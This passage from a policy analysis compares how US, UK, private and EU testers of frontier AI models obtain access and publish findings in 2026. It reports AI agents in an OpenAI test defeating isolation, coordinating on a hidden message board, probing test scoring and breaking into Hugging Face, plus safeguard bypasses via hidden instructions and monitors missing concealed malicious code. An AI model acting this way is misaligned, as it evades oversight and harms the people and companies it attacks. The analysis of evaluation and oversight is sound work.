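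Secrecy makes it almost impossible to tell how much those companies influenced the rules. Outsiders would not know if the framework let a model pass after one attempt at each task, so they could not object. They also could not tell whether the reviewers had followed the framework. More than two dozen organisations on the left and right asked for its release in September (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The White House was still withholding key documents in November.

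In late September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump reached another voluntary agreement with leading AI companies and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they kept to it. The agreement therefore provides even less outside checking than an access deal, which at least lets a tester see the model.

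### Export controls in place of a testing law

The American government had already shown in June that it could stop a model without a testing law. It imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic then shut both models down for everybody. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from other countries, not to determine whether a product is safe for Americans. According to Forlini, the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

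The controls had the effect of a release gate, but they lacked most features of a testing system. An aircraft manufacturer knows in advance which requirements its design must meet. In Anthropic's case, no published standard set out what the models had failed or what would make them available again. A finding by Amazon, which has commercial interests of its own, reportedly triggered the controls. The controls also gave CAISI no right to examine a model or publish what it found.

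They nevertheless seem to have changed other developers' behaviour. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had shown officials a new model before its release. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models had both received government approval before wide release, which would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

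This fits the economic models of voluntary agreements, because refusing had become riskier. Before June, a developer that refused a review risked Congress passing a law in a year or two. Afterwards, it risked losing a product within days, with no known way to get it back. A review of up to 30 days looks minor by comparison. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the result a "de facto licensing regime".

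American testing since June is therefore only partly voluntary. But the officials who can impose export controls hold the power, not the testers, so a developer has much more reason to please the Commerce Department and the White House than CAISI. The episode is poor evidence about compulsory testing, because it involved compulsion without an independent tester or rules for one to apply. It does show how a government may act in an emergency if it has no better legal tool.

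Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, said at the July hearing that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. Oxford researchers warned MPs the same week that the country could not rely on continued access (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

### The case for cooperation

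Companies may show a tester they trust things that lawmakers would not think to require. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the companies' own accounts, the access OpenAI gave the institute included "helpful-only" versions of its models, which developers train to answer even dangerous requests.

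This access led the companies to fix flaws in their systems. UK AISI and CAISI attacked successive versions of the filters that protect Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found that hidden instructions and coded messages could get past the filters, and Anthropic changed the design. CAISI also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. Under some conditions, an attacker could use the flaws to take control of a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

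A law might not produce this cooperation. A statute would have to list what a developer must hand over, and the developer's lawyers might then supply only what is listed, as late as the law allows. Engineers who see a tester as a colleague will answer a question the same afternoon, but they may be more guarded if the answer could delay their launch. Cooperation brings a similar gain in Ayres and Braithwaite's game.

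That is a good reason to value the cooperation, but a weaker reason to oppose a legal duty, because a law can set a minimum that companies may exceed. Whether they would exceed it depends on why they cooperate now. If they want free expert help finding flaws, they will still want it after a law passes. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's attacks on safeguards, told the New York Times that developers "actually strengthen their system with us", which suggests this motive is real. If they cooperate mainly to show that a law is unnecessary, the extra access might disappear once the law exists.

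The depth of access also varies. According to The Star, UK AISI's researchers do not receive information on how developers train their best models, although the institute's website says it has privileged access to their "development approaches". The interim results on Mythos 5 suggest that a tester can run short of time even when the developer is generous. Most of the evidence for deep cooperation comes from the companies and testers themselves, and reports of successful teamwork make them all look good.

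Deeper access also gives a tester more to lose. In the earlier model, honest reporting was worth 8, access was worth 10 a round, and the tester softened its report once the risk of expulsion passed 20%. If deeper access is worth 20 a round, the tester softens its report at any risk above 10%. Deeper access therefore makes a tester better informed but also easier to frighten, even if the developer doesn't intend this. A legal minimum would limit the tester's loss, because a displeased developer could withdraw only the access beyond that minimum.

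### Britain's argument over a statutory footing

The Labour government once planned to go further than voluntary deals. Labour's Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said the party would put the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and require the leading labs to release their safety data (PoliticsHome, *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*). The promised bill did not come, and in March 2026 the AI minister said that UK AISI needed no additional statutory powers and that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*).

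Narayan made a more careful argument in July, saying that Britain had won its access to companies' models "as a result of capability, not statute". None of the companies trains its models in Britain or is legally based there, yet they let UK AISI test their models because its staff are good at it. Narayan did not rule out a statute, but argued that a change that put this access at risk would have to offer something better.

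This is partly persuasive. UK AISI's budget and staff do seem to explain why developers take it seriously, and a legal right is of little use to a tester that cannot run the tests. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the institute to the factory inspectors Britain first appointed in 1833 because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. But the comparison supports the other side at least as well, since those inspectors had laws to enforce.

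Pressure for a law grew after the summer's incidents. On 4 September the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) listed the government's response, which included £115 million for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents, but no duty on developers to have their models tested. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action on AI more broadly. By October Narayan was promising to legislate "wherever necessary". In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

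The proposals differ in how much they would compel. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants mandatory testing before release and suggests enforcing the principles that most leading developers accepted voluntarily at the Seoul summit. Those developers would find it awkward to call such a law unreasonable, because they have already promised to do what it requires. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed powers of access and the power to stop a model as separate gaps, so Parliament could grant the first without the second.

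On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement with four "guardrails", one of which would let independent experts check how developers manage risks (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He wants to reach the agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It is planned to come before any British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so UK AISI will probably depend on voluntary access for at least another year.

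The institute's warning makes waiting to legislate harder to defend. In a letter that Burnham made public the same day, the institute's director and research director wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI "may only become available once it is already under way". The March argument that the government could legislate quickly once something went wrong depends on the government noticing in time.

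A British law giving UK AISI a right of access would help in an ordinary disagreement with a developer. But when the White House asked American companies in September to keep models from UK AISI, such a right would have forced them to choose between two governments, and they might have obeyed their own. Britain probably needs an understanding with Washington as well.

### Whose pressure has mattered more

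Developers influence both testers by choosing launch dates, which can shorten a test. The British government also withholds the list of tested models, partly to protect commercial secrets. Both testers recruit from the companies they examine. UK AISI's technology chief used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, invested early in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining UK AISI.

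Most staff at UK AISI earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. They could presumably get such offers again. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, the hope of such a job can influence testers even when no company threatens to withdraw access, so a law compelling access would not remove that influence. Rules on future employment might remove it, but they would also put off the people the institute most needs.

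In the American case, though, the visible interventions came mainly from the government.

| Event | Who acted | Who stood to gain | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's director forced out after four days | White House officials | No obvious company | Political direction |
| CAISI stops publishing | Not known | Developers with poor results, or officials who wanted quiet | Unclear |
| Review framework stays secret | White House | Companies that have read it | Political direction, perhaps with capture of rules |
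| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Commerce Department, reportedly after a finding by Amazon | Anthropic's rivals | Political direction, with company influence possible |
| CAISI staff asked to report informally to the White House | Not known | The White House | Political direction |
| Short testing window for Mythos 5 | Not known, but developers set launch dates | Anthropic, if it wanted an early launch | Company influence possible |

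Burns's removal is the hardest to classify, but the dispute between Anthropic and the administration makes politics a likelier reason than preventing capture. Keeping a company's former employee away from its tests is a normal precaution, but Burns had given up the shares, and CAISI could have let somebody else oversee the tests of Anthropic's models.

UK AISI also has political ties. Its technology chief also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, arguably a closer tie than CAISI's informal reporting to the White House. So far, the visible results have differed from CAISI's. Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from the institute the day after he received it, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The letter's warnings helped the prime minister's case for an international agreement, and a letter that embarrassed the government might have stayed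 private. Political direction can increase or reduce the publicity a tester's findings get, depending on what ministers want people to hear.

Parliament has had less success getting answers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director that MPs' July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Such delays matter because a tester inside the government needs someone other than ministers to check on it.

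This is only one comparison, and the two testers differ in budget, staff and history as well as in their governments. But developers gave CAISI wide access, and it still stopped reporting publicly. A legal right to examine models would not have kept its director in place or ensured that its reports were published. CAISI would also have needed a director whom the White House could not easily remove, a secure budget, and a right to publish even if the government or the developer objected.

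## What private evaluators' contracts allow them to publish

Private evaluators don't answer to ministers, but they usually test unreleased models under an agreement with the developer. The terms of that agreement can determine what they see, what they may publish and whether they get access again. These terms became contentious in September 2026, when the leading companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

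In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said it would set up an embedded programme, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such deals should contain. The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation, the same access as senior employees who assess the same risks, and no other significant business with the developer. It also calls for several evaluators at each company, who can say publicly where they disagree. Some signatories work for organisations that have since signed such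 deals, so the letter partly serves their interests, though it also limits the business they can accept.

### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out. Faculty's job is to attack Anthropic's newest models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developer intended. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, twenty times CAISI's budget.

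Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which seems to break the letter's rule against other significant business. A fixed fee would satisfy the letter's separate rule against payment that depends on the findings, but Accenture would still have reasons to be lenient. It could lose a very large contract, and a report that Anthropic's models are dangerous would raise awkward questions about its own heavy use of them.

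Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. The Gujarat experiment, in which a central fund paid the auditors, supports that preference. But a pool would achieve much less if Anthropic could still choose who received the money.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

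- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers.
- METR plans to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
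- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the terms but thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. He made an exception for Goodfire's role, which looked more like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, though Goodfire might hope for another offer.

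Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. This is a much cleaner arrangement than Anthropic's with Accenture, but it relies on the evaluator having other funders. OpenAI also chooses the evaluator and approves each staff member Transluce sends, and it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for people who will handle valuable secrets, though a developer could also use them to keep out a known critic.

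The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered whole organisations, each would depend on a single developer, and in the softening model described earlier, that dependence makes an evaluator more likely to be lenient. A ban on individual staff would do less harm, because their employer could send other people to other labs.

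### What an evaluator may see

A developer that can decide what the evaluator examines has little need to edit the report. Suppose training a model takes ten stages and a problem is visible in only one. An evaluator that sees one stage chosen at random has a 10% chance of finding the problem. If the developer knows where the problem is and chooses the stage, the chance may be zero, and the evaluator can truthfully report that it found nothing wrong.

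Transluce has six weeks of access to a few of OpenAI's models, starting in early December. It can read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It can also review some of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents setting out the case that a model is safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. In return, Transluce may publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce says the pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

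Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. In the Boeing case, a whistleblower gave congressional investigators the survey on undue pressure, and few people would do that with their employer listening.

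Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they have learned informally.

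Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumors, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that may be true and damaging. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

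By 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding. If the report is right, Apollo has much less access than Altman promised, but is willing to criticise OpenAI while it still needs its cooperation.

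### Who can cut the report

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

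The two sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Stan (2026) summarises the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its relationships. It said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but a new firm needs Anthropic's approval for its reports until the firm knows the models better. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large.

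The sources were anonymous and described negotiations, in which each side may ask for more than it expects to get. But neither reply contradicts the main point, and Anthropic confirmed that it has a power of approval over some evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control.

Anthropic's reason is understandable, since a team that doesn't know a model well could misread a result and publish a serious mistake. But Anthropic could deal with that risk by commenting on a draft and publishing a reply. A right to approve reports also lets it hold back correct ones. New firms are probably the worst ones to put under this rule, because they have no reputation to protect them and, in New York, the new garages were the most easily swayed. Anthropic named Faculty as an embedded evaluator only in September. If the rule covers Faculty, its publication rights would be among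 the weakest of any evaluator, even though its budget is one of the largest known.

OpenAI's November agreements are better than what Reuters described. Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. First, OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request cuts to intellectual property "and other non-public information". The open letter would also allow cuts, but only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's wording is much broader, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

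The second restriction may matter more. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. A developer's most capable model is often unreleased, and its staff may already be using it for research. If that model were dangerous, the public would not learn about it from Transluce.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful but hard to enforce, because a company can nearly always give another reason. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring system misses four in ten attempts by a model to hide malicious code, because the system reads only the model's final answers. The company asks to cut the explanation, which reveals how its security works, and then the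 figure, which would tell attackers how likely they are to succeed. The evaluator ends up reporting only that monitoring "has gaps in some settings". Each cut is defensible, but together they leave a report as mild as one from a tester afraid to criticise the company.

The main protection in these contracts is therefore the right to tell readers about the cuts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as essential. They make heavy cutting more embarrassing and let readers put less trust in a report that has lost its evidence. However, the notice can look the same whether the company is hiding bad news or protecting a real secret. The time limit that the letter proposes would help, because readers would eventually see what was missing.

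Companies can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before they become public. Security researchers have long given developers similar time, and Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explains when an AI evaluator should do so. Transluce warns developers in advance about a flaw if criminals could soon exploit it and a technical fix is feasible, as with a trick that defeats all of a model's safeguards. It treats most bad behaviour by models, such as unreliability or harm to users' wellbeing, separately because the security rules fit it less well. A report that a chatbot flatters its users would help an attacker very little, so the developer has less reason to ask for a delay.

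### The case for protecting trade secrets

The companies reasonably fear that embedded staff could take valuable methods to rivals, and they may soon sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. A valuable training method can be described in a page, and a company can't make it secret again once a competitor knows it. There are few qualified evaluators, so the same people are likely to work with several competing companies over time.

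Confidentiality can also improve an evaluation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies might have shared far less if METR had been free to publish everything it saw. Even if an evaluator with this much access can publish only part of what it sees, the public can learn more from it than from an evaluator limited to what ordinary customers see.

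Company secrets and evidence of danger overlap, as a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters. For example, the rewards a company uses in training may be among its best ideas and may also explain why its model learned to cheat. No contract can separate secrets from safety evidence completely, so it matters who decides what can be published in disputed cases and who sees the full report.

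Under Transluce's agreement, a contact at OpenAI handles disputes first. Transluce can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and which Transluce describes as independent. Transluce can also go to the committee directly, and the committee receives the uncut findings. Somebody with authority therefore sees everything, which is better than leaving the cut material in a lawyer's files. But the committee is still part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing. A government agency could receive the same uncut version under secrecy rules without making the company's rivals any more likely to see it.

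Some protections against leaks would do more harm than good. The companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams as they work. This might catch somebody copying files, but the developer would also learn which problem the team was investigating before the team had finished. Cooling-off periods before evaluators can work for a rival seem a better way to prevent leaks. OpenAI's protocols include them, along with disclosure of conflicts of interest.

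### How the deals end

A developer can drop a critical evaluator after a six-week pilot by not arranging another. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be finishing its first report at about the time it negotiates for the second. In the softening model, the prospect of future access has the most influence at that point, even if nobody at OpenAI mentions it.

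Longer contracts with fixed renewal terms would reduce this pressure, but would also keep incompetent evaluators in place longer. The open letter's signatories want protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even when an evaluator's findings are unflattering. Such funding could keep an evaluator in business after a developer dropped it, but would not restore its access.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

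The best evidence that critical findings get published is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), released on 26 August. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated OpenAI's July incident. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

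OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in its hacking test isolated from each other. METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined an attack lasting several days. They seemed to be trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI because they showed that its agents had defeated the isolation and planned together on a large scale.

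OpenAI published its own technical report at about the same time, so readers could compare the two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, credited OpenAI with some good practical steps, but complained that it had mostly confirmed what people already knew and reflected little on its decisions and safety culture. He found METR's report far more revealing. This is one commentator's judgement, but such comparisons are rare, and in this case the outside evaluators seem to have told the public more than OpenAI did.

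Still, candour was fairly easy in this case, because OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, and OpenAI had already confirmed what happened. A company in that position may want an outside investigation because people won't believe its own. METR's work is weaker evidence of what would happen if an evaluator found a problem that nobody outside the company suspected.

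METR's November report on Anthropic comes closer to that situation. It assessed how much the company was using AI to speed up the development of new models, and it raised fears that AI might soon build more powerful AI without human help. NPR reports that some people responded by calling for new regulation. Anthropic had reason to dislike that reaction, but the finding also suggested that the company was ahead of its competitors.

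OpenAI's later dealings with METR may be more informative than either report. Less than three months after the August investigation, OpenAI announced plans for two more assessments with METR, one of which would cover its largest reinforcement learning run, so a harsh report evidently did not end the relationship. That should reassure METR, perhaps the best-known private evaluator. Prestigious stock analysts similarly kept their place on conference calls after a downgrade. A small, unknown firm can't safely assume it would be treated the same way. OpenAI was also under intense public pressure that autumn and presented the November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House's September accord. Dropping its best-known critic then would have looked terrible, but OpenAI might behave differently when it is under less pressure.

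### Proposals to replace private terms

Several proposals from 2026 would end developers' control over some of these terms. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

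FINRA is a private organisation that most American stockbrokers must join. It inspects them, can fine or expel them, and gets most of its money from their fees. A similar body for AI could pool the developers' money and assign the evaluators, much like the arrangement in Gujarat. It could also set one rule for what developers can cut from evaluators' reports, so that no developer could demand a stricter contract than its rivals. But the companies would help design the body and write its rules, which would make it easier for them to bend the rules in their favour. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and its members can't leave if they want to stay in business. A purely voluntary version would lack both protections.

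Under accreditation, private auditors would still do the work, but they would have to qualify for it. The signatories of the open letter want conditions like theirs "standardized, codified, and enforced", and they point to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that METR and Transluce already use. An accrediting body could refuse any firm that sells other services to the developer or accepts a contract giving the developer approval over its report. Developers would then have to offer acceptable terms or go without an accredited audit, but this would put pressure on them only if a law, an insurer or a large customer required one.

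Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests what an accredited audit might examine. The developer would make specific safety claims, such as that its training did not reward a model for undermining oversight, and the evaluator would try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. It would be harder to hide a failure in vague wording because readers could see the result for each claim. The developer might still choose claims that were easy to defend, so someone else would need to set a minimum list of claims to test.

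Accreditation alone would not stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, as New York's licensed garages show. A scheme would be much stronger if the accrediting body also assigned auditors to developers.

Under a legal right of access, which British MPs proposed in November, a developer could no longer refuse a tester's request or let the relationship lapse. But such a right normally belongs to a public tester, so private evaluators would benefit only if the law let that tester appoint them. The right would also not change the rules on publication unless the law dealt with them separately.

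| Contract term | Private deals in autumn 2026 | Industry standards body | Accredited auditors | Legal right of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Developer | Body could assign one | Developer picks from a list, unless the scheme assigns | Public tester, or a firm it appoints |
| Payment | Developer, or the evaluator's own funders | Pooled fees from members | Developer or a pool | State |
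| Access | Developer decides on each request | Common minimum, agreed by members | Minimum that auditors must insist on | Law |
| Cuts to the report | Developer requests or requires them | Common rule, agreed by members | Scheme could forbid the developer's approval | Unchanged unless the law covers them |
| End of the deal | Developer can decline to renew | Body could reassign evaluators | Developer can change auditor, unless the scheme assigns | Developer cannot end access |

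The proposals could be combined, so that a law guarantees access, a public body assigns accredited evaluators, and a levy on developers pays them. Legislators could also make a much smaller change, leaving private contracts in place but cancelling any term that stops an evaluator from reporting a serious danger to the government. The developer could still keep its trade secrets from competitors and negotiate over the public report.

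## Compulsory testing of AI in the European Union and China

The European Union already has a legal right of access like the one British MPs proposed in November. Its AI Act applies to any company that supplies AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. The act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for the most powerful of them, which it calls "models with systemic risk". The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces these rules. China also requires companies to have public chatbots assessed, largely to control information.

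### What the Commission can demand

The act makes developers do most of the testing. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, and the European Commission can investigate if it isn't satisfied. The Commission's powers come from *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluation, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. It publishes these articles with the 2026 amendments marked.

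| Power | When the Commission may use it | Start date | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check that a developer is following the act | 2 August 2026 | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| Evaluate a model, itself or through experts | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | 2 August 2026, with detailed rules from 10 August | None |
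| Request measures, up to a recall | Where "necessary and appropriate" | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Fine a developer | For an intentional or negligent breach | 2 August 2026 | None |

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before these powers, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). During that year the Commission could ask for cooperation but could not punish a refusal.

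The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover also applies to a developer that refuses access. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 does not contain one. A 1% maximum would give a developer with a serious breach to hide a reason to refuse an inspection, since failing it could bring a 3% fine.

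In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus package. Christoph had explained in May that the proposal would delay duties on "high-risk" uses of AI but leave the powers over general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission's published text of the four articles shows no amendments. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the package expanded the AI Office's role by making it the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

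### How a compulsory evaluation would work

The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). An evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. It can even specify how fast the model must respond.
2. The developer provides access, which can include everything its own employees have. The Commission may ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the ability to change the system while it runs.
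3. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.
4. The Commission's staff run the tests, or it appoints outside experts to run them.

These terms are much stronger than those in the private contracts, which let OpenAI veto Transluce's staff and its requests for more access. Under the EU's rules, a developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert because of an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

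The Commission also has to consider an expert's ties to developers, including shared staff, shared ownership and any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. It doesn't have to reject everyone with such ties, and probably couldn't. METR, Apollo and Transluce all made agreements with OpenAI this autumn, and Christoph notes that few evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The Commission may often have to choose between experienced testers with ties to the industry and independent testers with less experience.

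The Commission's rules are weaker on publication. Experts must keep confidential information secret, and the rules give them no right to publish their findings. An adverse finding would at least reach officials who can act on it, but the public would depend on the Commission to disclose it.

The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the AI Office as a function of the European Commission, so it is not a separate agency. The Commission also wants to attract AI investment and negotiates trade with the United States. A developer can't end an evaluation by withdrawing access, but the testers' superiors have other reasons to avoid a dispute with the developer.

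### The gap before release

Stan described the new powers as letting the Commission evaluate models before release. That is doubtful, because the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The exemption became important after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the act covers models that escape a test. OpenAI could argue that the model was still in development. The Commission could reply that a test stops being purely internal once agents attack a real company. It could also point to its own guidance on when a model counts as on the market. Models that a developer uses only for its internal processes can be exempt, unless they are models with systemic risk.

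If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. However, it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the act, so an alarming test result may not be enough. EU law requires developers to give access to their models, but it does not generally require models to pass an official test before release.

### Four months of enforcement

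The EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, Stan reports, whereas UK AISI had published its test results in April. The prospect of legal powers evidently did not get the EU access any sooner than expertise and good relations did for Britain. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic had not released the model to the public and the EU could not yet compel access.

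The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

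That could be favouritism or the sensible cooperation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Outsiders can't tell which if they don't know who got a request or what the others had already handed over.

The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's hacking incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. The requests followed the AI Office's judgment that the companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised Euronews' reporting. Compulsion has a clear advantage here, because a voluntary tester can tell a company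 that its documents are inadequate but can't fine it for failing to improve them.

No compulsory evaluation has become public, so the EU has no findings to compare with UK AISI's. It is too early to say whether a tester with legal access reports more candidly than one with voluntary access.

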